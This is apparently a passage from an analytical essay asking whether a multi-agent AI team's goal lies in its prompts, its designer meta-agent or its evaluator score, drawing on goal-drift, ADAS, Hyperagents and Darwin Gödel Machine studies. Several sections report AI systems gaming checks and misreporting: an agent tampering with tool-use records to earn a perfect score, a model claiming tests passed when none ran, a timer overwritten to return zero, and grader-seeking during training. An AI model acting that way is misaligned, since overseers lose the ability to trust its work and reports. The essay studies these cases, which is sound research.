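*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, from 2025 and since succeeded by others, and an even more explicit prompt. Under the same kind of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini pursued profit for 30 quarters with almost no drift. For a single agent with a clear prompt, then, the prompt had become a good predictor of what the agent would do.

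The written goal was a much worse guide once the agent had a misleading history. Menon and colleagues had other models continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, leaving the written goal unchanged for the ten additional quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the written goal. A new coder on the repair team could also drift if a redesign kept the old coder's log.

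Another experiment by Menon and colleagues closely resembles the intervention on the task prompt described earlier. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited its system prompt to require low emissions, without sending any message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on pursuing profit even though the stored goal had changed, but the version of Claude that reasons first did switch. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that carried on had missed the edit or disregarded it.

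They also tested what happens when the system prompt asks for profit and a user message right after it asks for low emissions. Three of the models show how little the results of one test reveal about another:

| Model | Follows an edited system prompt | Follows the system prompt over a contrary user message | Resists drift inherited from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | always | yes |
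| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | yes | rarely | no |
| Qwen3-235B | no | mostly | no |

Recovery from inherited drift also depended on the setting. Most of the models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the written goal was to put insured patients first but the pressure was to treat the sickest first. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Users can cause a milder form of the problem by changing their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises the request. As the conversations filled with withdrawn and outdated instructions, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. In a separate test, making the system write out the requirements still in force before it answered raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A program that tracks which sentences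 currently express the goal can therefore bring the second premise closer to being true.

Both goal-drift studies mainly test a single agent with one statement of its goal, and they make it choose between two clearly opposed options. When drift is inherited, it passes from one agent to its replacement rather than between agents working together. In a team, an agent's role prompt normally differs from the task prompt, but neither study gives an agent two such prompts.

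### From the task to the subtasks

In a team, the user's words usually reach the working agents through an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal assistants, calls the connection between an orchestrator and a subagent "fundamentally a prompt". The orchestrator describes the subtask in ordinary language, and the subagent interprets it based on its own persona and context. There is no formal specification in which anything the orchestrator left out would show up as an empty field.

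In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy in a simple case. They asked for lists of facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent looked up every item with a search tool, or an orchestrator had to delegate the items to other agents, which searched and returned only their final answers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. For facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements averaged 0.77 accuracy. For later facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the team 0.66. A team whose orchestrator could choose when to delegate scored 0.64.

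Some of the loss came from the paraphrase. One orchestrator had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a recent book, but mistook it for a film and told another agent to find the year of the most notable film with that title. An agent that follows such a request does what its prompt requires, but the team still fails the user. Other failures involved what the agents reported back. One orchestrator recalled 2022 as the year of a novel, so it treated its subagent's answer of 2016 as wrong. Another kept sending agents to a website that blocked them, because no agent had reported the block. So only part of the nine-point loss came from losing the task, and some came from poor searching or misplaced distrust.

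*AppSci-Bench* (2026) isolates the omissions more cleanly. An orchestrator has subagents write the code for new AI applications, and a hand-off loss counts only when the orchestrator had a necessary detail and never passed it to any subagent. This happened in 29 of 292 builds. In one, the missing detail was the name of the data field that held a contract. The coding agent guessed several names, all wrong, so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review. On compliance tasks, builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18 and the others averaged 0.44, although harder builds may also have more details to lose.

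Paraphrasing drops some kinds of information more than others. In the simulated office workflows in *EAIR* (2026), a manager sent a message expressing some uncertainty, and other agents summarised it and passed it on. The first summary left out the uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases, whereas the scope of the matter shifted in at most 3.3 percent of cases at any handover. In one run, an approval that nobody had given emerged over several handovers, and an agent that had earlier noticed it was missing later asserted it in an email. If the repair team's planner behaves like this, it will pass on "fix the date function" to the coder but probably leave out "I think some customers use the time-zone setting".

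The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a classification of handover errors into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. The missing field name fits as a data gap, and the book that became a film seems to be a case of referential drift.

### How often teams lose the task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard reference on failures of whole systems. It covers 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent. Its failure categories come from a close analysis of 150 records, and the experts who applied them agreed well (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

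| Category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), violating the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), violating the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), straying from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
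| Verification | 24% | incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The rates are out of date by now, but one contrast in them is striking. Violations of the task specification were about eight times as common as violations of a role specification. Agents seldom stepped out of their parts, and the systems often produced something the user hadn't asked for. (It may also be easier to stay in a role than to satisfy a task, so the contrast doesn't prove that role prompts have a firmer grip.)

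A small experiment with ChatDev, one of the seven systems, supports the same conclusion. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents as executives and programmers. When a user asked it for Wordle, the game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day, it wrote a program with a short fixed list of words. Cemri and colleagues made the prompt more explicit, ruling out a fixed list, but ChatDev still used one. They then improved the role prompts without changing the user's prompts or the model, which raised ChatDev's success rate over a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a step that checked the result against the overall task raised it by 15.6 points. These changes inside the team brought it closer to what the task prompts already required.

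### When the task prompt and a role prompt conflict

Even with perfect handovers, a role prompt would still give an agent a narrower aim than the task does. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term goal drift for cases in which an agent puts its role ahead of the overall task. In the paper's example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough because its role is to pass only those that are beyond doubt. The other agents then revise correct answers and sometimes spoil them. Version A of the repair team could fail in the same way. A reviewer told to approve only patches that certainly preserve the interface might reject every patch, and the date function would still crash every 29 February.

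An agent that sees the whole task may still need training before it can usefully correct the others. Shen and colleagues built a steering agent that reads the overall goal and the record of the work so far and can intervene during a run. In a team with five roles, the untrained steering agent made the results worse. After training on the outcomes of its interventions, it improved them by 5.34 points. The steering agent had the overall goal both times, so the training added the ability to judge when the work had strayed from that goal and what to do about it.

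The company could also add a line to every role prompt giving the task prompt priority. Every agent would then need to see the task prompt, which loses some of the benefit of short, separate contexts. The line also adds another instruction for a model to weigh against the rest, and Menon and colleagues found that models differ widely in how they rank conflicting instructions. It would not correct a reviewer that interprets the task prompt as requiring endless rejection.

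A current model working alone, with explicit instructions and no misleading history, will mostly do what its prompt requires, and a role prompt predicts fairly well what one member of a team will do. But when the task prompt and the role prompts conflict, their wording often doesn't determine which prevails. Whatever the task prompt requires, the reviewer's veto decides the outcome in version A, and a majority of coders decides it in version C.

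It also matters who wrote the role prompts. If the company wrote the reviewer's prompt, a conflict with the task prompt is a drafting mistake, and the company can correct it based on what it originally wanted. If a meta-agent wrote the prompt, it may call for strictness because strict reviewers did well in the meta-agent's trials, which an engineer could not learn even by reading every prompt in the team.

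## The meta-agent's objective as the goal

An engineer who can't tell from a role prompt why the reviewer has to be so strict might look next at the meta-agent that wrote the prompt. If everything the meta-agent writes serves its objective, perhaps that objective is the goal of the whole system.

### How ADAS builds a team

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced the ADAS method, in which each team is a Python function that takes in a question, calls a language model under various role prompts, and returns an answer. The search repeats four steps:

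1. The meta-agent reads an archive of designs and their scores. At the start, the archive contains a few designs by people, such as one in which a model criticises and revises its own answer.
2. The meta-agent describes an idea for a new design, writes the code, and reviews its own proposal twice.
3. A program tests the design on a set of validation questions and computes its score. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
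4. The program adds the design to the archive along with its score, whether or not the score is good.

Hu and colleagues ran this loop for 25 or 30 rounds, with GPT-4o as the meta-agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the teams. The best maths team solved 53.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 39.0 percent for the best hand-made design. In reading comprehension, the best team scored 79.4 out of 100 and the best hand-made design scored 65.8. The gains in science and general knowledge were much smaller.

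### Two requests in one prompt

The meta-agent is prompted to design "an optimal agent performing well on" a named domain, such as school mathematics in several languages, by proposing "interestingly new agents". This wording makes novelty only a means to performance. But in the first self-review, the meta-agent has to judge whether its proposal is interesting compared with the archive and suggest a different one if it isn't, so novelty is also a requirement in its own right.

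Only performance counts towards the score. Novelty affects which designs the meta-agent tries, and nothing in the finished teams needs to pursue it.

The best team for a set of visual puzzles shows what happens to the two requests. Five calls to the model each produce a candidate program, and the team discards any that solves none of the worked examples. One agent then comments on the remaining programs as a human might, and three others comment as experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. Another agent revises each program up to three times. A final agent reads the three programs that solve the most examples and writes the answer.

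The researchers scored this team only on whether its output grid was exactly right and did not require readable code. The meta-agent gave one agent the aim of readability, presumably to improve the team's results. The team's overall goal is easier to see in the ranking step, which counts solved examples. If someone replaced that count with a readability rating, the team would start to favor readable programs even if they failed.

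The published code also shows that a part can do something quite different from what its designer meant. According to a comment in the code, one step structures the feedback "to avoid redundancy". The step actually splits the feedback into single words, deletes the repeats and joins the rest in no particular order. The agent that revises the programs therefore receives a jumble. (The team still solved 13.7 percent of the puzzles, and the best hand-made design solved 8.0 percent.)

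So neither request becomes the team's goal unchanged. The meta-agent succeeds when it produces a good team, and a team that adopted this objective word for word would respond to a maths problem by designing another team. The team itself succeeds when it answers the question correctly.

Teams that a meta-agent had designed solely for maths still worked on whatever question they received, so they hadn't inherited a translated version of its objective, "do well at maths". Hu and colleagues gave the three best maths teams reading-comprehension questions without redesigning the teams, and they scored between 70.4 and 71.9. That was better than any hand-made design, though well below the 79.4 of the team that the meta-agent had built for reading. The search for maths teams seems to have left them somewhat less suited to reading.

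### Author and spokesman

Someone who locates the goal in the meta-agent's objective can accept all this and still hold that the team's aims derive from the meta-agent's, as an employee's duties derive from a firm's aims. The readability expert exists only because the meta-agent wrote that role, and a meta-agent with a different objective would have written different roles. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat example also supports this view, since the thermostat owes its apparent purpose to its designers.

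*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) describes an older view of this kind from political philosophy, the authorisation theory associated with Thomas Hobbes. According to this theory, a group becomes an agent when its members authorise some smaller part of it to speak and act for everyone. The group's goal is whatever this spokesman pursues on its behalf. If the meta-agent is the repair team's spokesman, finding the team's goal only requires finding the meta-agent's.

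Pettit calls this "redundant realism". As Townsend reports it, the charge is that group agents exist under the theory, but any claim about them could be restated as a claim about individuals. For example, "the repair team wants short patches" would mean only that the meta-agent wants short patches and has written the prompts accordingly. Pettit objects because he thinks suitably organised groups have minds of their own.

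Redundancy of this kind is no reason to reject the view, and an engineer might welcome having one prompt to read instead of a dozen. But it does make the view testable. If the team's goal is just the meta-agent's objective, then knowing that objective should be enough to predict what the team steers toward. It wasn't enough to predict the behavior of the maths teams, which worked on reading questions when they were given them.

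The comparison with Hobbes also fails because Hobbes's members exist before their spokesman and give him his authority, while the agents in an ADAS team are created by the meta-agent and authorise nobody. A spokesman also acts while the group is acting, but the meta-agent designs the team and then takes no part in its work. The nearest thing to a spokesman in the puzzle team is the final agent, which writes the answer, and in version A of the repair team it is the reviewer.

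Someone can also use a group for a purpose that the group doesn't have. In Townsend's example, a television station asks three viewers whether it should drop *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* for an evening to show Olympic diving. The viewers' answers serve the station's purpose. If the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the same answers would serve their own purpose as a group. By the same reasoning, a meta-agent's purpose in building the repair team doesn't automatically become the team's own goal.

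### A designer that has left

In ADAS, we can tell without running the earlier test that changing the meta-agent's objective after the redesign has stopped would have no effect, because the finished teams run on GPT-3.5 and never call the meta-agent. The goal can therefore reside in the meta-agent's objective at design time, but not at run time. This limit doesn't apply to a system that changes its own structure halfway through a task, because its meta-agent can still intervene.

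Even at design time, the ADAS meta-agent may design less purposefully than the four steps suggest. Hu and colleagues attribute their results largely to the archive. They trace the feedback mechanism of the best puzzle team to ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which did especially well at first. This history would also fit a designer that works towards an objective over many rounds and learns along the way.

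El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the meta-agent really learns from its earlier designs. They ran the search in three ways, changing only what the meta-agent could see when it wrote the next design. It saw either every earlier design, as in ADAS, or only the seven designs the search had started with, or the seven best designs so far. In each case they took the design with the highest training score and tested it on new questions. The table gives the results, averaged over three runs:

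| | Best starting design | Meta-agent sees every earlier design | Sees only the seven starting designs | Sees the seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse with its full history than with none of it. Showing it the seven best designs, as El and colleagues recommend, gave the highest training scores, but on new questions this was no better on average than starting afresh each time. Most of the differences are small given only three runs, though the ten-point gap in maths is harder to dismiss.

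The history made the designs worse, possibly because the meta-agent was asked for novelty. With every earlier design in view, it may have to propose something stranger to count as interesting. The teams it designed under this condition did differ more from one another in which questions they got right, although El and colleagues warn that their measure also makes weak teams look different. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by removing the request for novelty.

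If a meta-agent that ignores its earlier designs does as well as one that is shown the best of them, the search looks more like thirty separate attempts than one long project. The objective in the prompt still influences each attempt, but much of the improvement in the teams then comes from selecting the best one, which is done by the researchers rather than the meta-agent.

The evidence on cost is similar. In the formula given earlier, ADAS in effect sets λ, the weight on cost, to zero, because Hu and colleagues optimised for performance alone. El and colleagues found that the resulting teams cost more per question than the starting designs. The better answers repaid the cost of the search on only two of the four datasets, and only after about 15,000 questions. A company that wants to limit cost would therefore get a team that wasn't optimised for it. The result can't show whether the meta-agent's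 objective or the score was responsible, because both left out cost.

### When the meta-agent can rewrite itself

In ADAS, people write the meta-agent's prompt and it never changes. Hu and colleagues pointed out that the meta-agent is an agent too, so a similar search could improve it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built a system that does this. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which can rewrite any code in the program, including its own. (The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improving coding agent that got its instructions for each change from a procedure people had fixed by hand.)

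The meta-agent can edit the prompts of both agents, the tools they use, how they read a model's output, their memory and logs, how they handle errors, the order of steps, and the number and arrangement of calls to the language model. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model itself, the total number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues fixed these partly for safety and partly to stop the system from gaming its evaluation.

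The first meta-agent's entire instruction was to "modify any part of the codebase" at a given location, with no mention of improvement. It also received the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left. In a later version of the program, the system had written itself a new prompt that describes a meta-agent "tasked with improving the agent system" and gives it the goal of finding weaknesses in the code and the results.

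This system probably had a direction before it wrote an objective into the meta-agent's prompt. A language model trained to be helpful will probably take "modify" to mean "improve", especially when it has a folder of test results, and versions with higher scores were more likely to become the parents of new ones. The self-written objective would then partly describe where the system was already going. Equating the system's goal with that objective would instead imply that the system started with no goal and then gave itself one.

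Zhang and colleagues reported large gains after running the system five times for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median score rose from 0 to 0.710 on held-out papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 on a held-out robot task. The initial task agent scored 0 on the papers because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of that gain came from learning the format. On a coding benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, roughly in line with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

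When Zhang and colleagues kept the first meta-agent in charge throughout, the scores reached only 0 and 0.213. They present this as a replication of the ADAS approach, which seems a bit unfair to ADAS, because the ADAS prompt includes the objective to maximise and theirs includes only an instruction to modify the code. Some of the benefit of self-modification may therefore have come from the system writing down an objective that ADAS had from the beginning.

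Another experiment separates the meta-agent's skill from its aim. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on reviewing papers and training robots and set them to grading Olympiad mathematics, with the meta-agent frozen so that it could improve only the task agent. When both agents were transferred, the median gain after 50 rounds was 0.630. Transferring only the meta-agent, with a fresh task agent, gave 0.620. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, and there was no gain when neither was transferred. So nearly all of what transferred was in the meta-agent. It brought useful habits, such as keeping records of which changes had worked, and these helped with whatever the new evaluation measured. It can hardly have brought a commitment to reviewing papers or training robots, because it now produced better maths graders.

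But some aims do pass from the meta-agent to the task agent. In one run, the paper reviewer had begun to accept 94 percent of papers and was right only 52 percent of the time. The meta-agent recorded a target of 62 to 64 percent accuracy and a rejection rate of 55 to 65 percent. It then rewrote the reviewer's prompt with thresholds of about 40 percent acceptance and 60 percent rejection, and told the reviewer to reject borderline papers. One maths grader's prompt came to include a similar target, that only about 5 percent of solutions should get a mark of 6.

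No user had asked for a rejection rate; the reviewer's task was to judge the paper it was given. A reviewer that sees one paper at a time can't fill a quota, but the instruction will probably make it harsher. An experimenter could test this by giving the reviewer papers from a conference that accepts nearly everything, with and without the thresholds. If it rejects more good papers with the thresholds, an aim that began with the meta-agent is influencing the task agent's decisions at run time. That influence would come from the thresholds in the task agent's prompt, so it would continue even if someone deleted the meta-agent.

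Self-modification also makes it unclear which meta-agent's objective should count. Each version's meta-agent writes the next version, including the next meta-agent, so several meta-agents with different instructions may have shaped the final task agent's prompt. Adding a higher-level meta-agent to supervise them would raise the same question about the supervisor, and Zhang and colleagues reject that design because it leads to an endless series of levels. Only the five fixed items are guaranteed to stay the same across all versions.

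In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues unlocked one of the five and let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. The average score over papers and robots started at 0.030. It reached 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the system could change the rule, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. These differences were not statistically significant. The random result is still some evidence for the meta-agent's importance, because the programs improved a good deal even when high scorers had no better chance of becoming parents, although scores still decided which version the researchers tested at the end. The system's changes to the rule are some evidence against it, because in every run the system soon replaced random choice with a rule that favoured versions with high scores and gave a bonus to versions it had rarely tried.

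## The evaluator's score as the goal

The repair team has changed twice, but the company has scored every version with the same hidden tests. In Hyperagents, the evaluator also stayed fixed, while even the meta-agent's instructions could change. If the scoring method stays fixed while prompts and roles change, the score seems a better place to look for the goal than any text the system can rewrite.

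The best argument for this view is that the hidden tests are a better guide than the current role prompts to how the repair team will behave after fifty more redesigns. Few of those prompts will survive that long. The fiftieth version will probably pass most of the tests, and it may well delete the time-zone setting whenever that makes a repair easier, because no test uses it.

A reason to treat the evaluator's score as the team's goal is that changing it would eventually change the kind of team that survives. The score also stays the same across versions, but that is weak evidence, because the programming language does too and nobody would call it the team's goal.

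### How a score shapes a line of designs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program and used a benchmark to choose among the results. The agent's language model stays fixed, but the program around it can change, including its tools, prompts and order of steps. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs, receives a proposal for a new feature, and writes the feature into its code. The search then tests the new agent. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

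A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, so the score doesn't decide which of these agents are kept. A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, already having many offspring makes it less likely, and every agent keeps some chance. The line that led to the best agent includes two versions that scored lower than their parents. The score therefore affects how often an agent becomes a parent more than whether it stays in the archive, though the researchers pick the highest scorer at the end.

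### Selected for and pursued

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. On a common account of biological function, pumping is the heart's function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, whereas the sound made no difference. This explains why hearts exist without implying that they want anything. Animals do want things, mostly food, warmth and mates, but few animals could have any idea of leaving offspring.

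Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applied this distinction to reinforcement learning, in which a training process strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. People often reason that if training selects agents for high reward, the resulting agents will try to get reward. Turner points out that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that optimise their genetic fitness. Selection also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours agents that go to red things just as strongly. (The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of human motivation, which want reward to be both a simple learning signal and something that people try to achieve.)

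For example, the company kept version B of the repair team because of its results on the hidden tests. But when version B repairs a bug, it steers toward passing the visible tests, because its verifier responds only to those. Repairs that passed one set usually passed the other, but when a repair passes only one set, version B will go by the visible tests.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on new tasks are consistent with this. The agent that did best on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. An agent whose only goal was a high SWE-bench score would have had no reason to attempt them. Like the maths teams that ADAS designed, this agent had become better at a kind of work and did that work whenever it was given a task of that kind.

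An agent sometimes learns to pursue a goal that conflicts with what its trainers intended. Langosco and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their best-known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still moves competently, but to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that making such an agent better at predicting the effects of its actions could make things worse, because it would plan more effectively for the wrong goal. A repair team that became more skilled with each redesign could likewise pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

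*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways an evaluator can combine scores from different situations. One trains for the highest average reward, and the other for the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the best it could have got there. Suppose the company has a hundred old bugs, and a hidden test checks the time-zone setting for only one of them. A team that ignores the interface might solve the other 99, so a search that accepts anything close to the best average could keep that team. The team's regret on the remaining bug is as large as possible, so a search that minimised the worst regret would reject the team.

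The paper proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training comes close to maximising the average, but not when it comes close to minimising the worst regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, but they didn't always find the policy the theory recommends. No way of combining scores would help with the original date function, because none of its tests detects the damage.

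### Models with beliefs about their grader

Turner's 2022 argument assumed an agent that knows nothing about reward when its training begins, but language models have read about reward, graders and tests before anyone starts rewarding them. In a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes that this prior knowledge makes it more plausible that training will strengthen a habit of thinking about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that puts the reward signal above the task. One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", and that their idea of the task is closer to what graders reward than to what people intend.

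Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents claimed that graders prefer a certain coding style and that the model's developer prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure of interest, which they call the grader gap, is

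rate of the style when graders like it and the developer doesn't − rate of the style when the developer likes it and graders don't.

A model that used the style 70 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second would have a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap would be about zero if neither party influenced the model's use of the style, and negative if the model followed the developer.

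Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, but there was much less change when the documents set the developer against the user and left graders out. In one test of honesty, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, and whether a late version did so depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

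*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly reports that a model relied more on hints about reward and less on direct instructions as its training continued.

These experiments weaken the claim that a trained system pursues only the things that happened to accompany its reward. They also suggest how a score could affect the repair team at run time. The coder can't see the hidden tests, but it can guess what a company would probably test and write its patch accordingly. The patch would then depend on what the coder believes about the tests. The finished team would carry on as before if the company secretly replaced the tests, but the patches might change if the company falsely told the coder that it had replaced them.

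### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that a set of tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

They tested each new version of the agent on three coding tasks. For each task, a version could earn up to one point if the log contained no invented tool use. It earned a further point if the log was clean and the model used tools every time the program called it. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2. To detect invented tool use, the program put special labels on the record of every real tool call, and a checking function looked for those labels in the model's own text. They would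 appear there only if the model was imitating a call. The agent couldn't see the checking functions while it was rewriting itself.

The search ran for 150 rounds. One version scored 1.67, the average of full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. The earlier versions it was built from had first improved the record of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting text about a tool call that hadn't happened. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider this version a partial solution that didn't game the score.

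Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. Despite an instruction not to, it had altered the records the check relied on, so the check could no longer detect the invented tool use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this objective hacking, optimising a measurable objective without fulfilling the spirit of the task. They found that it happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions, but they don't say by how much.

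An agent that can read a check can write code to satisfy it, which would explain why visibility made a difference. But hiding the functions didn't prevent the perfect score, and the agent may not have been aiming for one. A comment in the altered code describes the alteration as a change of format. If the agent was only tidying up and broke the check by accident, the search would still have given the result a high score and a better chance of offspring. The instruction to leave the labels alone may also have given the agent a clue about how the check worked. The published code doesn't show which of these happened.

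### Whether gaming requires a goal outside the score

If the system's goal is the task as people described it, the version that scored 1.67 is better than the one that scored 2.0, which failed at the task and also disobeyed an instruction. If the goal is the rewriting agent's objective, which version is better depends on what that agent was trying to do in that round. It might have been asked for a tidier record and produced one.

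If the goal is the score, the search succeeded because it found the best possible version, and anyone disappointed with the result must have had a different goal. The score could measure invented tool use only while the labels and the check worked together, so someone who locates the goal in a pattern would say that the rewrite broke the pattern and kept only the score.

Hardly anyone would want to use the version with a perfect score, which seems to count against treating the evaluator's score as the goal. The word "gaming" also suggests that the goal is something other than the score. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that does badly on a true reward, which nobody can write down. By this definition, a score can be gamed only if it fails to capture some other standard.

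However, that standard may belong only to the researchers. They wanted a model that uses its tools and were disappointed by the perfect-scoring version, but their disappointment doesn't show that the system had the same goal and failed to meet it. "Gaming" implies that some bearer has a goal outside the score, and that bearer can be the user. A defender of the evaluator's claim can therefore use the word consistently.

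The defender has more trouble explaining what the finished version does, because there is no sign that the score, which steers the search, also steers the finished agent. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates training that exploits a badly specified reward from a model that cheats at a task in front of it, and warns against inferring one from the other. Nobody trained the model in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so any exploiting happened in the search or when the agent rewrote its own code. Once finished, the perfect-scoring version just attempts coding tasks. If the researchers repaired the check and ran that version again, it would presumably behave as before, though it would lose its advantage over the other versions if they restarted the search with the repaired check.

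The case also weakens the argument from persistence. One reader of Turner's later post mentions an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another asks whether the timer is part of the reward function or only an input to it, like a camera, and prefers the second answer. The same question arises for the record of tool use, which the agent's own code produced and the checking function read. The evaluator stayed fixed throughout the search if it is only the checking function, but if it includes the record, the agent rewrote part of it. Either way, a score of 2.0 no longer meant what it had before, so keeping the formula fixed didn't guarantee that the goal stayed the same.

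### A system with two evaluators

The benchmark score plays no part in how Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANTA*, reorganise a team. Their system designs a team of up to five agents for each question and can change the design while the team is working. After one round of work, an auditor, which is itself a language-model process, looks through the record for signs of trouble:

- two agents carrying out the same action, such as sending the same email
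- evidence that never reached the agent writing the final answer
- agreement among agents that have low confidence or unresolved questions
- an answer that nobody checked

If a problem is serious enough and looks repairable, a planner may revise the team once, and the team gets a final round. A revision consists of at most three operations. The planner can add an agent, put an agent in charge of a new subgroup, change how a group interacts, add or remove a link, or change what information an agent receives. Ordinary code rejects any revision that breaks the rules, for example by exceeding the limit of ten agents. (If the task mainly involves searching for information, a fixed rule reduces the team to a single agent instead.)

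The system never shows the auditor whether the benchmark counts the answer as correct. The auditor's prompt tells it to recompute any claim it can check, so it can assess some content as well as procedure. The restriction is tighter for the system's "playbook" of lessons about which teams work well. A run counts as a good example if it raised no flags and ended in a sufficiently firm consensus, and the prompt for writing the lessons forbids calling a run "correct" or "right".

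Huang and colleagues nevertheless judge MANTA by its success on benchmarks. They used five, with 30 questions each, and ran every experiment three times. MANTA averaged 74.0 percent and the next best system, ADAS, averaged 68.2, but the results varied widely by benchmark. MANTA did best at finding information on the web and at planning, but on a benchmark of office tasks it scored 43.3 percent and ADAS scored 66.7. With so few questions, it's hard to know how well MANTA's overall lead would hold up.

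Across all 450 runs, the first audit and the benchmark disagreed fairly often:

| First audit | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No repair recommended | 208 | 42 |
| Repair recommended | 125 | 75 |

Runs in which the auditor recommended no repair ended in a correct answer 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for runs in which it recommended one, so the audit helps predict correctness. But on the planning benchmark, the auditor recommended a repair in only one of the 21 runs that ended in a wrong answer. Agents can make the same mistake and agree on it without leaving anything suspicious in the record. In web searches, the auditor recommended a repair in 83 of 90 runs, and about three quarters of those runs ended in a correct answer.

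If an experimenter replaced the benchmark's answer key with a false one, MANTA would still build the same teams and give the same answers. In ADAS or the Darwin Gödel Machine, a false key would change which designs score well and therefore what the search produces. So MANTA's goal at run time can't reside in the benchmark.

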